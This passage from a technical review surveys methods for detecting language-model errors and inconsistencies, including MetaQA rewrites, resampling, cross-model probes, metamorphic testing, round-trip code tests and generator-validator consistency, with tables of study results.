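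Results also depend on the choice of questions. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) tested 16 older open models and found that most of their errors on TruthfulQA persisted when the prompt changed. On a medical dataset, many more answers varied. TruthfulQA is therefore an especially hard test for a method that relies on variation, and it is where MetaQA had its largest lead with GPT-4o.

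Nobody seems to have rerun MetaQA on newer models, so these results describe models from 2024 or earlier. Later studies have tested MetaQA's main components separately.

### Why rewriting might expose what repetition misses

In the brain example, most of SelfCheckGPT's samples repeated the 10% figure, so its score was only 0.2. Yang and colleagues expect rewriting the answer to expose inconsistencies because it changes the model's input, as moving a sentence does in the preposition test. They also argue that judging each rewrite independently keeps earlier outputs from influencing the verdict.

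Judging a claim is also a different task from answering a question. A model asked what percentage of their brains humans use may answer with the familiar 10%. The full claim that humans use only 10% of their brains probably appears in the training data alongside explanations that it is a myth, so the model may recall the correction only when the prompt states the claim.

MetaQA changes both the wording and the task, so we can't tell from its comparison with SelfCheckGPT which change helps. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about the task. It doesn't include MetaQA, but it compares SelfCheckGPT with a method that asks the model to judge its own unchanged answer, and finds that judging alone can beat resampling, though not with every model. Scores are AUROC, the probability that a method gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher error score than a randomly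 chosen right one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. On question answering with two Qwen3 models, judging scored 0.77 and 0.74, while two versions of SelfCheckGPT scored between 0.60 and 0.63. With two Llama 3 models, judging scored 0.72 and 0.68, slightly below SelfCheckGPT's 0.70 to 0.74.

Rewording alone seems to add little. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, compared ways of estimating whether an answer is right, using 16 models and six benchmarks. On all six, paraphrasing the question did slightly worse than repeating it. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the AUROC was 0.773 for paraphrasing and 0.792 for repetition. Putting a neutral sentence on the same topic before the question worked better than either, at 0.823. These results apply only loosely to MetaQA, which rewrites the answer rather than the question.

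A rewrite can reveal much more when it changes something the wrong answer depends on. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) shuffled the options in 48 multiple-choice science questions, which changed the letter of the right answer but not its content. GPT-4.1 usually repeated its answer when the order was fixed, but its most common answer stayed the same after shuffling for only 56% of the questions. Part of its agreement came from a preference for certain letters, which repetition alone could not reveal.

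Negations may disturb a model more than restatements. In *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?*, Imel and Qi (2026) asked three small models for the probability of a claim and, in a separate run, the probability of its opposite. The two should add up to 1. In simulated discussions, where the model also saw other participants' estimates, Qwen3-4B's sums averaged 1.18. In a controlled test, all three models' departures from 1 were two to ten times as large as the changes caused by a paraphrase. Every such pair contains one true claim and one false one, so this weakness could make MetaQA flag true answers as well as false ones. About 30% of the GPT-4o answers it flagged were correct.

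### Errors that a model repeats every time

Resampling can't catch an error that the model repeats every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how common such errors are. (This is a different group from the one that devised the preposition test.) They recorded each model's answer at temperature zero, then 15 more at temperature 0.5. They called a wrong first answer a self-consistent error if all 16 answers meant the same. Two answers meant the same if an automatic check found that each implied the other.

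The cut-off at 15 samples is somewhat arbitrary. If a model gives the same wrong answer 95% of the time, all 15 samples will match it with probability 0.95¹⁵, or about 46%. More samples would therefore reveal variation in some errors counted as self-consistent.

Tan, Sun and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with between 1 and 72 billion parameters on science and trivia questions. Larger models were more accurate because they made far fewer errors that varied between samples. The number of self-consistent errors, in which a model repeats the same wrong answer, stayed about the same or rose slightly with model size. Resampling could therefore expose a smaller fraction of the larger models' mistakes.

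The next experiment tested four methods of detecting errors on four models and two datasets. The first uses the average probability of the answer's tokens. The second is P(True), the model's own estimate of the probability that its answer is right. The third, semantic entropy, measures how much ten sampled answers differ in meaning. The fourth is a probe, a small neural network trained on labelled examples to recognise errors from the model's activations. The table gives the range of AUROC values.

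| Method | Self-consistent errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| P(True) | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Probe trained on the same dataset | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |
| Probe trained on the other dataset | 0.69–0.79 | 0.86–0.92 |

Semantic entropy's sharp drop in performance follows largely from how self-consistent errors are defined. The samples for these errors all agree, whereas those for some correct answers vary, so the method often rates the errors as more reliable than correct answers. The declines for P(True) and the probes are more informative because neither method uses repeated samples. They suggest that models also show fewer signs of doubt beyond varied answers when they make these errors.

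The eight comparisons did not include MetaQA, but P(True), which resembles MetaQA's judging step, had an AUROC above 0.5 in all of them. This gives some support to Yang and colleagues' claim that a model can reject an answer it would always repeat. The support is weak in places, such as for Qwen2.5-14B on science questions, where the AUROC was 0.53, barely better than guessing.

Newer models also make confident, repeated errors. Ding analysed 50 samples per question from GPT-4.1 on four-option graduate-level science questions. When at least 80% of the samples agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. In a smaller check with ten samples per question, Claude Opus 4.7 reached that level of agreement on 88% of 48 questions and was wrong on 36% of those. Some of the questions may be ambiguous or have the wrong answer in the key, which would inflate both error rates. *The Alignment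 Paradox* (2026) examined only answers that a model had given a probability of at least 95%. Among these, agreement between samples was close to chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.535 for Mistral-7B and 0.516 for Qwen-8B.

Resampling can still work well when a model's errors vary. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026), a small model running on a user's device gave confident false answers to 57.3% of 103 factual questions. Withholding an answer when five samples disagreed cut this to 4.9%. However, the system then answered only 28.2% of the questions, and the number of correct answers fell from 44 to about 24.

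### When one model writes and judges the rewrites

In MetaQA, the same model gives the answer, rewrites it and judges the rewrites. Suppose the model firmly treats Sydney as the capital of Australia. It will answer "yes" to "Australia's capital is Sydney" and "no" to "Sydney is not the capital of Australia". If it judges all ten rewrites this way, H is 0, as it would be for a well-learned true answer. One mistaken association produces all ten verdicts, so their agreement doesn't show that the answer is true.

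No threshold can separate a false answer with a score of 0 from a true answer with the same score. *A statistical measure of trust in generative AI* (2026) notes a similar limit for methods that look for self-contradiction, since many fabrications don't produce any. Some of the fabrications that passed in GPT-4o's case may have scored above 0. An answer can fail on four of ten rewrites and still pass, with an H of 0.4. A lower threshold would catch such answers but would also flag more true ones.

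The writing step can also fail, as the double negation about the brain shows. A tester could fix this by checking the rewrites, but even perfect rewrites would not expose a false belief that the model holds consistently.

### Adding evidence from a second model

A second model may not share the belief. Among the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors, Tan, Sun and colleagues found that only 9.6% led Llama3.1-70B to make the same error consistently. They therefore built a cross-model probe. The second model reads the question and the first model's answer, and a separate probe estimates from its activations whether the answer is wrong. The combined error score is

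score = (1 − λ) × s₁ + λ × s₂

Here s₁ is the estimate from the first model's activations, s₂ is the estimate from the second's, and λ is a weight between 0 and 1, chosen on separate data.

For self-consistent errors, adding the second model raised the AUROC in all eight comparisons, to between 0.81 and 0.93 with probes trained on the same dataset and between 0.79 and 0.88 with probes trained on the other dataset. On Qwen2.5-7B's answers to science questions, its own probe scored 0.825. Adding even the small Llama3.2-3B raised this to 0.845, and adding Llama3.1-70B raised it to 0.879. With Qwen2.5-72B as the second model, the best λ was 1, which means the combined score did not use the first model's activations. Some of the benefit may therefore come from the second model's greater knowledge.

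This gain requires labelled answers to train the probes, which gives up MetaQA's main advantage. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) avoids the training by measuring how low a probability the second model assigns to the first model's answer. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, the average AUROC was 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. Results on trivia questions were mixed. When Qwen2.5-7B checked Llama-3-8B's answers to questions that came with a supporting text, the AUROC was 0.772, but the same measure computed with Llama itself reached 0.885.

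Models from different companies can also share mistakes. Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 science questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both got 15 of them wrong, and chose the same wrong option on 10. GPT-4.1 also chose the same wrong option as Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 10 of the 14 questions both missed, and as Claude Opus 4.7 on 6 of 12. The first two overlaps were well above what chance would produce given the models' preferences for certain letters, but the third could be chance. These shares are not comparable with the 9.6% from Tan, Sun and colleagues, who also counted questions that the second model answered correctly. But they suggest that giving MetaQA's rewrites to a second model would work better for errors peculiar to one model than for widespread misconceptions like the 10% myth.

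## How often rewrites fail to preserve meaning

One of the ten rewrites in the MetaQA example was supposed to negate the original claim but repeated it instead. Every consistency score depends on the assumption that such errors are rare. Moving a sentence nearly always preserves the number of prepositions, but when a question is about meaning, someone has to check the rewrite.

### A hand check of 36 kinds of rewrite

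Cho and colleagues ran a large check of this kind. They reviewed 1,024 papers and found 44 that stated metamorphic relations (rules linking the outputs for related inputs) for language software. These papers contained 191 different relations for 24 tasks, and most of the relations required the output to stay the same. They implemented 36 of the relations and applied them to four tasks: answering questions about a passage, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, scoring how positive a film review is, and naming the relation between two things in a text. They ran about 561,000 tests in total on three models.

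On average, the models failed 18% of the tests. The rate was 12% for questions about a passage and 32% for naming relations. GPT-4 failed 14% of its tests, compared with 18% for Llama 3.1 and 21% for Hermes 2.

The researchers then read 967 of the failures, choosing three for nearly every combination of model, task and relation. (The paper's introduction gives the number as 937, but three from each of the 324 combinations would make 972, which is closer to 967.) They judged 62% to be real errors by the model and 38% to be false alarms. The share of all tests in which the models erred could be higher or lower than about 11% (62% of the 18% that failed), because the sample gave rare kinds of failure as much weight as common ones.

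The share of false alarms also varies widely around the average. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2026), in *LLMORPH*, report a range of 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and the task. Earlier studies of language software had reported rates between 0% and 57%, so large language models don't seem to have made the problem much worse.

### What caused the false alarms

Faulty rewrites were the most common cause. Some changed the text too much when the answer should have stayed the same. For example, a model that doesn't recognise "apitpul" as a misspelling of "capital" has not necessarily made a mistake. Others changed the text too little when the answer should have been different.

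Whether a rewrite is faulty can also depend on how finely the task divides its answers. Replacing "great" with "superb" caused problems because the models had to score each review on a scale, and the software treated two scores as equal only if they were within 0.1. The change from "good" to "excellent" that Zheng and colleagues describe is valid because the model only has to choose between positive, neutral and negative.

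In other false alarms, the rewrite was fine but the software compared the answers badly. It counted two answers as matching only if their similarity in meaning was at least 0.8. In the question-answering task, 31% of the false alarms occurred because the software failed to match "unknown" with an equivalent answer. Tests with numerical answers avoid this problem.

One of the 36 relations left the text unchanged, so it shows how often a test fails without any rewrite. The table compares it with six others.

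| Change to the text | Tests failed |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| Different capitalisation | 10% |
| Unrelated sentence added at the end | 11% |
| Sentences shuffled | 14% |
| Paraphrase | 17% |
| Words replaced with synonyms | 19% |
| Characters replaced at random | 23% |

Changing the capitalisation caused no more failures than changing nothing. Most of the failures in the upper rows may therefore come from chance variation or poor comparison of the answers. Comparisons between relations are rough because the researchers did not apply every relation to the same mix of tasks. For instance, they shuffled sentences in only two of the four tasks.

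Rerunning failed tests doesn't filter out faulty rewrites. Among the failures that the researchers read, 46% of those caused by a faulty rewrite recurred in all ten runs, compared with 21% of the real errors. If a rewrite changes the question's meaning, a model that answers the new question correctly will probably do so every time, so the test will keep failing. A tester who kept only the failures that recurred in every run would discard most of the real errors and keep nearly half of the faulty rewrites.

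### How a few faulty rewrites produce many false alarms

A false-alarm rate of 38% means that 38% of the reported failures came from faulty rewrites. The share of all rewrites that are faulty can be much lower. Suppose a tester makes 1,000 rewrites, of which 900 preserve the right answer and 100 change it. The model wrongly changes its answer on 10% of the sound rewrites, which gives 90 real errors. It also changes its answer on 60 of the faulty ones, where a change is correct. The tester sees 150 failures, of which 60 (40%) are false alarms, although only 10% of the rewrites were faulty.

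Now suppose a better model makes half as many errors on the rewrites that preserve meaning. It produces 45 real errors and the same 60 false alarms, so false alarms make up 57% of its failures. The same set of rewrites becomes less reliable as models improve.

### Mechanical edits and rewrites by a language model

Of the 36 relations, Cho and colleagues implemented 15 with fixed rules or standard software and the other 21 by prompting Hermes 2. A fixed rule makes exactly the specified change, regardless of what the text means. A language model can take the meaning into account, but a tester can't be sure in advance what else it will change.

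Both methods produced some reliable tests. When the researchers mechanically inserted words or changed capitalisation, they caused few false alarms across several tasks. Hermes 2 also caused few false alarms when it put the nouns and adjectives of a review in capitals, which should make the review's sentiment stronger.

A mechanical edit as small as adding spaces can expose a real error. Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o a passage stating that the area in which a glacier forms is called a cirque, and asked which geological features glaciers form. They told it to use only the passage and write "unknown" if it couldn't answer. GPT-4o correctly wrote "unknown", but after they added some spaces it answered "cirque". Glaciers do carve cirques, but the passage didn't say so. Extra spaces can't change what a passage says, so there is no need to check whether this rewrite preserved the meaning.

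Chen and Besenk (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, compared the two methods more directly. They tested small models, with at most half a billion parameters, that they had trained to label film reviews, news stories and software issue reports. They masked the words in each text one at a time to find the one that most influenced the label. One mechanical edit deleted that word. Alternatively, a larger language model, gpt-oss-20b, removed the word or replaced it with a weaker one while keeping the sentence grammatical. Other rewrites added a distracting word, such as "disaster" in a favourable review.

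Human annotators judged whether each of 383 sampled rewrites kept the original label and read naturally. The sample also included rewrites made with other ways of choosing the word.

| Rewrite | Kept the label | Read naturally |
|---|---|---|
| Language model removes or weakens a word | 89.8% | 95.5% |
| Rule deletes a word | 73.7% | 43.5% |
| Language model works in a distracting word | 78.1% | 77.0% |
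| Rule puts a distracting word at the start | 81.1% | 42.1% |
| Rule inserts a distracting word at random | 81.0% | 21.7% |

The language model produced much more natural text than the rule did. It preserved the label more often than the rule did when removing a word, but not when adding one. A fluent rewrite may therefore be no more faithful than a clumsy one, and its errors are probably harder for a tester to notice.

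### Adding a check of meaning

Chen and Besenk also filtered the rewrites automatically. A separate model estimated the probability that the original text implied the rewrite and the probability that the rewrite implied the original. The filter accepted a rewrite only if both probabilities were above 0.08. Both directions matter because "The acting was superb and the plot was weak" implies "The plot was weak", but not the reverse. A second filter rejected rewrites that the language model GPT-2 scored as much less natural than the original.

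The filters removed most of the apparent failures. When the researchers deleted the most influential word from film reviews, DistilBERT, the smallest model, changed its label in 17.57% of cases before filtering and 1.71% after. When gpt-oss-20b removed or weakened the word instead, filtering lowered the rate from 7.10% to 2.54%. Deletion therefore seemed more than twice as good at finding errors before filtering, but was worse after it. This is probably because the word that most influences a review's label often carries the opinion, so deleting it can remove the basis for the label.

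The filters also reject sound rewrites, so the fall from 17.57% to 1.71% does not show that nine tenths of those failures were false alarms. The first filter accepted 189 rewrites, of which annotators judged that 179 kept the label, and rejected 108, of which 66 also kept it. (Two of the paper's column headings appear to be swapped, so these counts follow its stated precision of 94.7%.) The filter raised the share of rewrites with the right label from 82% to 95%, but it also discarded 27% of the sound ones.

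Some faulty rewrites still pass. One of Chen and Besenk's own examples changes "It provides a fresh perspective" to "It provides a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective." The lower of its two probabilities was 0.65, far above the cut-off, and it also met the standard for naturalness. But a model that labels the first sentence positive and the second negative is arguably correct. The researchers chose the cut-off using the same rewrites they were testing, setting it at the point where a stricter rule would start to remove failures more slowly. They acknowledge that this could bias the results.

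### Letting the model write its own version

In *Separating form and meaning*, Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes (2023) had the model under test translate the task into another language, then compared its answers to the original and the translation. A model that translates a question in effect treats the two versions as equivalent. If it then answers them differently, its answers are inconsistent with its own translation, whether or not a bilingual reader would accept that translation.

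When the model wrote the second version, its two answers may disagree because of a mistake in the translation, even if both are right. Ohmer and colleagues therefore needed controls to separate bad translation from inconsistent understanding. MetaQA has the same weakness.

They tested a version of GPT-3.5 from March 2023 on two tasks in English, German and Chinese. In the first task, the model had to decide whether two sentences meant the same thing. Many of the pairs used nearly the same words in a different order. In one pair, one sentence described the Tabaci River as a tributary of the Leurda, and the other described the Leurda as a tributary of the Tabaci. In the second task, the model had to decide whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. The table shows the share of answers that stayed the same when the model translated the whole task, only the instruction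 or only the sentences.

| Task | Translation | Whole task | Instruction only | Sentences only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | English to German | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Same meaning | English to Chinese | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| Same meaning | German to English | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Same meaning | Chinese to English | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Implication | English to German | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
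| Implication | English to Chinese | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Implication | German to English | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Implication | Chinese to English | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.72 |

When the researchers asked the same English questions twice, 99% of the answers stayed the same on the first task and 98% on the second. Chance variation therefore explains very little of the inconsistency.

### Bad translation or inconsistent understanding

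The results are easiest to interpret when only the instruction was translated, because the sentences being compared stayed the same. The instruction for the first task was little more than "Do the following sentences have the same meaning?" Native speakers approved its German and Chinese translations, yet 7% of the answers changed when the instruction was in German and 9% when it was in Chinese.

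The researchers measured the quality of the translated sentences with BLEU, which scores how closely the wording matches a reference translation. BLEU's correlation with consistency was never above 0.09. Keeping only translations with a high BLEU score raised consistency by at most three percentage points in seven of the eight cases. The exception was Chinese to English on the implication task, where consistency rose from 0.72 to 0.80, so poor translations probably lowered consistency somewhat there.

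BLEU can miss a small error that changes the answer. The English sentence "You can rent one passenger boats" lacked a hyphen between "one" and "passenger", and GPT-3.5 translated it as an offer of a single passenger boat instead of boats that hold one passenger. That translation would still match most of a reference translation.

Ohmer and colleagues therefore also read all 329 English-to-German inconsistencies on the first task and half of those on the second (664). For 78% of the cases on the first task and 86% on the second, they found no explanation other than the change of language. They attributed 10% and 7% to possible translation problems, and 6% and 7% to ambiguous wording. In another 4% on the first task, two different English sentences had become identical in German. The 78% and 86% are conservative figures because they leave out every case with such a flaw, even if the flaw might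 not have changed the answer. The model translated best between English and German, so translation problems may affect the Chinese results more.

The sentences about the two rivers were among the unexplained cases. The German translations were correct, but GPT-3.5 recognised the difference in meaning only in English.

Ohmer and colleagues also tested whether the model was inconsistent only because it was bad at the tasks. On the first task, its consistency after translation into German was 0.89 for questions it had answered correctly in English and 0.67 for those it had got wrong. When the researchers repeated the English questions, 98% of the wrong answers recurred, so they were not random guesses. The researchers concluded that the model had probably learned some of its correct answers separately in each language. If so, even two matching correct answers would not show that the model had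 recognised the questions as the same.

Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes added English paraphrases in a follow-up, *From Form(s) to Meaning* (2024). They used question templates such as "In what year was the writer [name] born?" and had a later version of GPT-3.5 reword only the template. A person could then check one rewrite by hand and know that it preserved the meaning for every name. On a template about Olympic downhill medallists, 61.5% of the answers stayed the same after the paraphrase, compared with 88.9% when the question was repeated unchanged. For the women's bronze medal in 1988, for example, the model named Brigitte Oertli with one wording and Karin Dedler with the other.

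The method works only if the model can rewrite the task. Ohmer and colleagues left out the paraphrases of a reading-comprehension test because GPT-3.5 sometimes ignored the passage and sometimes answered the question instead of rewording it.

### Round trips in code

Programs are easier to compare than sentences because a tester doesn't have to judge what a program means. The tester can run two programs on the same inputs and see whether the outputs match, however differently the programs are written. A limited set of inputs can miss a difference, but the tester can always add more.

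Min, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Accuracy* (not the 2020 paper with the same main title), used this in a test called IdentityChain. The model writes a program from a description, describes its own program, and then writes a new program from its own description. An invented example shows one round trip:

1. A person asks for a program that returns the second-largest number in a list.
2. The model writes program A, which removes duplicates, sorts the list and returns the second number from the top.
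3. Shown only program A, the model describes it as "returns the second-largest number in a list".
4. From that description, the model writes program B, which sorts the list without removing duplicates.
5. The tester runs both programs on the list 3, 5, 5. Program A returns 3 and program B returns 5, so the round trip fails.

*InverseCoder* (2024) expresses the same test as a formula:

s(x) = 1[ M(M⁻¹(M(x))) = M(x) ]

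Here x is the original description, M is the step from description to program, and M⁻¹ is the step from program to description. The equals sign means that the two programs behave the same when the test runs them. The first program's behaviour is the reference, so a wrong first program passes if the model repeats the mistake in the second.

Round-trip correctness, which Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin introduced in 2024, starts with existing code instead of a description. The model describes the code and then tries to recreate it from the description, as Maveli, Vergari and Cohen explain in *Can LLMs Compress (and Decompress)?* (2026). A tester can therefore use code from real projects without paying anyone to describe it.

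Either test can be too easy if the description repeats the program line by line, because the model then only has to copy it. A paragraph that includes its own word count allows the same shortcut.

### Finding the step that failed

A failed round trip doesn't show where the mistake occurred. In the example, the description left out the removal of duplicates, so the mistake seems to be in the third step. But the outputs would also have been 3 and 5 if the description had mentioned removing duplicates and the model had left the removal out of program B. The original request is ambiguous enough that either program is a reasonable reading of it.

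Min and colleagues argue that failure shows a model does not understand the meaning that a program and its description share. An incomplete description is weaker evidence than they suggest, because people also leave out details they understand. Longer chains make the cause of a failure harder to find, since each loop adds new chances for error. *EVALOOOP* tested 96 models over up to ten loops and reports that accuracy typically fell by between 2.65 and 47.62 percentage points. Models that were more accurate at the start did not always maintain their accuracy better.

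Maveli and colleagues avoided part of this problem by testing compression and decompression separately. They used four methods of compressing text without losing information. The simplest, run-length encoding, turns "aaab" into a list recording three a's and one b. The model received the program and a text, and had to work out the compressed version without running any code. In the reverse task, it had to recover the text from the compressed version. The researchers used ordinary programs to get the correct answers for both tasks.

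The researchers tested 15 open models with up to 33 billion parameters. The table shows the results for QwQ-32B, the strongest, before and after training on about 90 worked examples for each method. An answer counts as correct if at least one of five attempts was exactly right.

| Method | Encoding | Decoding | Encoding after training | Decoding after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run-length | 57.6% | 53.2% | 80.0% | 76.5% |
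| Lempel–Ziv–Welch | 18.0% | 12.6% | 87.5% | 62.5% |
| Arithmetic | 27.6% | 2.3% | 78.6% | 30.8% |
| Huffman | 0% | 7.9% | 0% | 35.0% |

The models would probably have scored close to zero on a full round trip with either arithmetic coding or Huffman coding. The separate scores for encoding and decoding show that their main weakness was decoding with arithmetic coding and encoding with Huffman coding. Larger and newer models might do much better on both, and the study included none of the leading commercial models.

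Maveli and colleagues conclude that models lack the internal coherence needed to reason about code in both directions, partly because many models can do each step but fail the round trip. Ordinary errors could produce the same pattern. A model that encodes correctly 57.6% of the time and decodes correctly 53.2% of the time will get both steps right only about 31% of the time if its errors are independent.

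## Judging one's own examples and explanations: agreement and medical errors

A round trip makes the model write twice. The generate-then-verify test requires less of the model, which writes once and then judges the result. Later researchers have extended this test from word counts to examples, explanations and exam questions, where a text editor can't supply the true answer.

### The "7 + 8" example

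In September 2023, ChatGPT answered 15 when asked for 7 + 8, but replied "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) used this example to introduce generator-validator consistency, the share of cases in which a model's judgement of an answer fits the instruction that produced the answer.

If consistency were measured by how often a model calls its own answer correct, a model that always says "correct" would get a perfect score. Li and colleagues prevented this in two ways. In some tasks, they asked at random for a right or a wrong answer, so the consistent judgement was sometimes "true" and sometimes "false". In others, they showed the model its answer next to an alternative, in random order, and asked it to choose. With either method, a model that always gives the same reply scores about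 50%.

GPT-4 was consistent 76% of the time on average, and GPT-3.5 79%. GPT-4 reached 95% on trivia questions but only 62% on puzzles in which it had to change one number in an equation to reach a new total. GPT-3.5 scored higher on average because of a task in which the models wrote as a given persona and then had to identify the persona from the text. GPT-3.5 often refused to write and named the persona in its refusal, which gave away the answer, much as Mistral's sentence about "precisely 58 words" did.

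Consistency also depended on the form of the question. Alpaca-30B, an open model, was consistent on 80% of trivia questions when it chose between a right and a misleading answer, but on only 51% when it had to label an answer true or false.

In arithmetic, consistency was a useful sign of accuracy. Li and colleagues found that 83% of Alpaca-30B's answers were right when its judgement agreed with them, compared with 66% of all its answers. The gain was much smaller for the 7-billion-parameter version (43% against 39%), and there was almost none on trivia questions. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) builds on this link, starting from the intuition that making a model more consistent will also make it more accurate.

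### Three families of tests

Mancoridis and Hitzig apply the same idea to concepts, by which they mean reusable rules or categories such as Bayes' rule or myocardial infarction. They start with a question from an existing benchmark. The model names the concept the question depends on, in at most three words. It then writes something to a specification and, in a separate prompt, judges or solves what it wrote. Their twelve tests fall into three families.

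The first family of tests uses edited multiple-choice questions. In the "none of the above" test, the model changes a question so that every original option is wrong, then adds "none of the above" to the options. For example, "What is 3 + 5?" might become "What is 3 + 15?", with 8, 9 and 10 still among the options. The model then solves the new question and is consistent if it picks the added option.

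The second family concerns explanations. In one test, the model answers a question correctly but gives a deliberately wrong explanation, for example that 2 + 2 is 4 because a digit is carried. It is then asked whether the answer is right and the reasoning wrong, and the consistent reply is "yes".

The third family concerns examples and properties. In one test the model names an example of a concept, lists attributes of that example, and then judges whether the example has them all. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the six-yard line at a soccer stadium and described it as clearly marked, frequently observed and strategically important. When the model saw this list again, it judged that the line did not have all of these attributes.

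As with the 56-word paragraph, a failure may come from the writing or from the judging. Mancoridis and Hitzig had GPT-5 Pro check the format of 200 outputs. It flagged 37, but the researchers read ten of those and ten that had passed, and found that all 20 followed the instructions. They did not check whether the outputs had the intended property, so the scores combine both kinds of error.

### Correcting for chance

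A model that guesses will agree with itself more often on a yes-or-no question than on one with five options. To make the tests comparable, Mancoridis and Hitzig rescale each score:

adjusted score = (p − p₀) / (1 − p₀)

Here p is the share of consistent results and p₀ is the share that guessing would give. An adjusted score of 0 means chance-level agreement, 1 means perfect agreement, and a negative score means less agreement than chance.

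Gemini 2.5 Pro picked "none of the above" 77% of the time. With five options, p₀ is 0.20, so its adjusted score is (0.77 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.20) = 0.71. On a yes-or-no test, where p₀ is 0.50, the same 77% would give 0.54.

This correction removes the benefit of guessing, but a model can still score well by always giving the same answer. Ten of the twelve tests end in a yes-or-no question, and in all ten the consistent reply is "yes", even when the question is whether an example is *invalid*. A model that always says "yes" therefore scores 1 on all ten, before and after the correction. These tests lack the randomisation that Li and colleagues used to rule out this strategy.

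### Which results count

Mancoridis and Hitzig exclude a result in four situations. The percentages are shares of the cases that reached each check.

- The model names no usable concept (15%). One such question asked which tribe Crazy Horse led, which tests recall of a single fact.
- The model gets the original multiple-choice question wrong (13%).
- "None of the above" could not be correct (25% of cases in that test). If a puzzle asks which of three books is leftmost and lists all three, no edit to the order can make every option wrong.
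- The model refuses to write the explanation (8%). GPT-5.2, for instance, declined to give a deliberately wrong reason for advice about exercise.

The second rule keeps a model from failing on a multiple-choice benchmark simply because it didn't know the answer to the original question. But the rules remove different questions for different models. A weaker model probably loses more of the hard questions, and a more cautious model loses more of those that ask for false explanations. Two models with the same score may therefore have taken tests of different difficulty.

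### How much the scores vary

The results cover 10 models, 491 concepts and 3,951 trials, with questions from five benchmarks on general knowledge, reasoning, medicine, finance and professional work. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and include GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model had about 33 trials per test, so only large differences between models are reliable.

The average adjusted score for "none of the above" was 0.40, which means the models picked the option they had just made correct only about 52% of the time. GPT-5.2 scored 0.13, GPT-5.1 0.20, Claude Opus 4.5 0.31 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.71.

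The table gives the average for the ten yes-or-no tests. The third column shows whether answering "yes" means approving of the text or finding fault with it.

| What the model writes | Adjusted score | A "yes" means |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, right explanation | 0.66 | Approval |
| Right answer, wrong explanation | 0.58 | Fault |
| Wrong answer, wrong explanation | 0.79 | Fault |
| Right answer, incomplete explanation | −0.08 | Fault |
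| Valid example of a concept | 0.89 | Approval |
| Invalid example of a concept | 0.67 | Fault |
| Example with true attributes | 0.78 | Approval |
| Example with at least one false attribute | 0.91 | Fault |
| List of examples | 0.60 | Approval |
| List of reliable properties | 0.77 | Approval |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows why the third column matters. It scored 1.00 on examples with a false attribute, but −0.23 on examples with true attributes and −0.48 on lists of examples. It found fault with every list that should have contained a false attribute, but also with 61% of the lists that should have been entirely true. Some of those lists may have contained mistakes, in which case the low score reflects careful judging.

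### The clinical mistakes

Mancoridis and Hitzig then asked whether more consistent models are also more reliable. They used the medical mistakes collected in *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations* (Proniakin, Fajardo and colleagues, 2025).

To build the collection, Proniakin and colleagues had language models play doctor and patient, and had other models pick out the doctor's mistakes. In one conversation, the doctor proposed an antidepressant to a patient taking ibuprofen and said there were no major interactions, although the combination raises the risk of bleeding. A model turned each mistake into a short patient message that might prompt the same mistake. Of 7,010 mistakes, 3,390 recurred when GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered these messages. Medical experts reviewed 299 of the 3,390 and confirmed 215, including a few duplicates.

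The experts checked the mistakes and the messages, but a language model judged whether each tested model had repeated a mistake. GPT-5.2 did best, avoiding 53% of the mistakes. GPT-4o avoided 15% and Mistral Large 13%.

For their analysis, Mancoridis and Hitzig chose 49 medical concepts from the tags attached to the mistakes, such as triage, epilepsy and chest pain. They calculated three numbers for each pair of a model and a concept:

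- *Vulnerability*, the share of mistakes with that tag that the model repeated.
- *Benchmark accuracy*, its share of correct answers to exam questions on that concept in MedQA, a standard medical test. The average was 0.90.
- *Self-consistency*, its average adjusted score over the twelve tests for that concept. The average was 0.66.

Many mistakes have several tags, so each mistake's weight is divided equally among its tags. Suppose three mistakes concerning low blood pressure have one, two and three tags. Their weights for low blood pressure are 1, 1/2 and 1/3. If the model repeats the first and third, its vulnerability is (1 + 1/3)/(1 + 1/2 + 1/3) ≈ 0.73.

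The analysis covers 440 pairs. It includes only nine of the ten models, because Gemini 3 Pro Preview was withdrawn during the project. There is little data for each pair. After weighting, 63% of the pairs are based on the equivalent of two mistakes or fewer.

### What a coefficient of 1.116 means

The researchers fitted this equation:

expected vulnerability = logit⁻¹(β₀ + β₁ × accuracy + β₂ × consistency)

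The function logit⁻¹ converts any number into a share between 0 and 1. The coefficient β₂ measures how vulnerability differs between pairs that have the same benchmark accuracy but different consistency. A positive value means the more consistent pairs have more mistakes.

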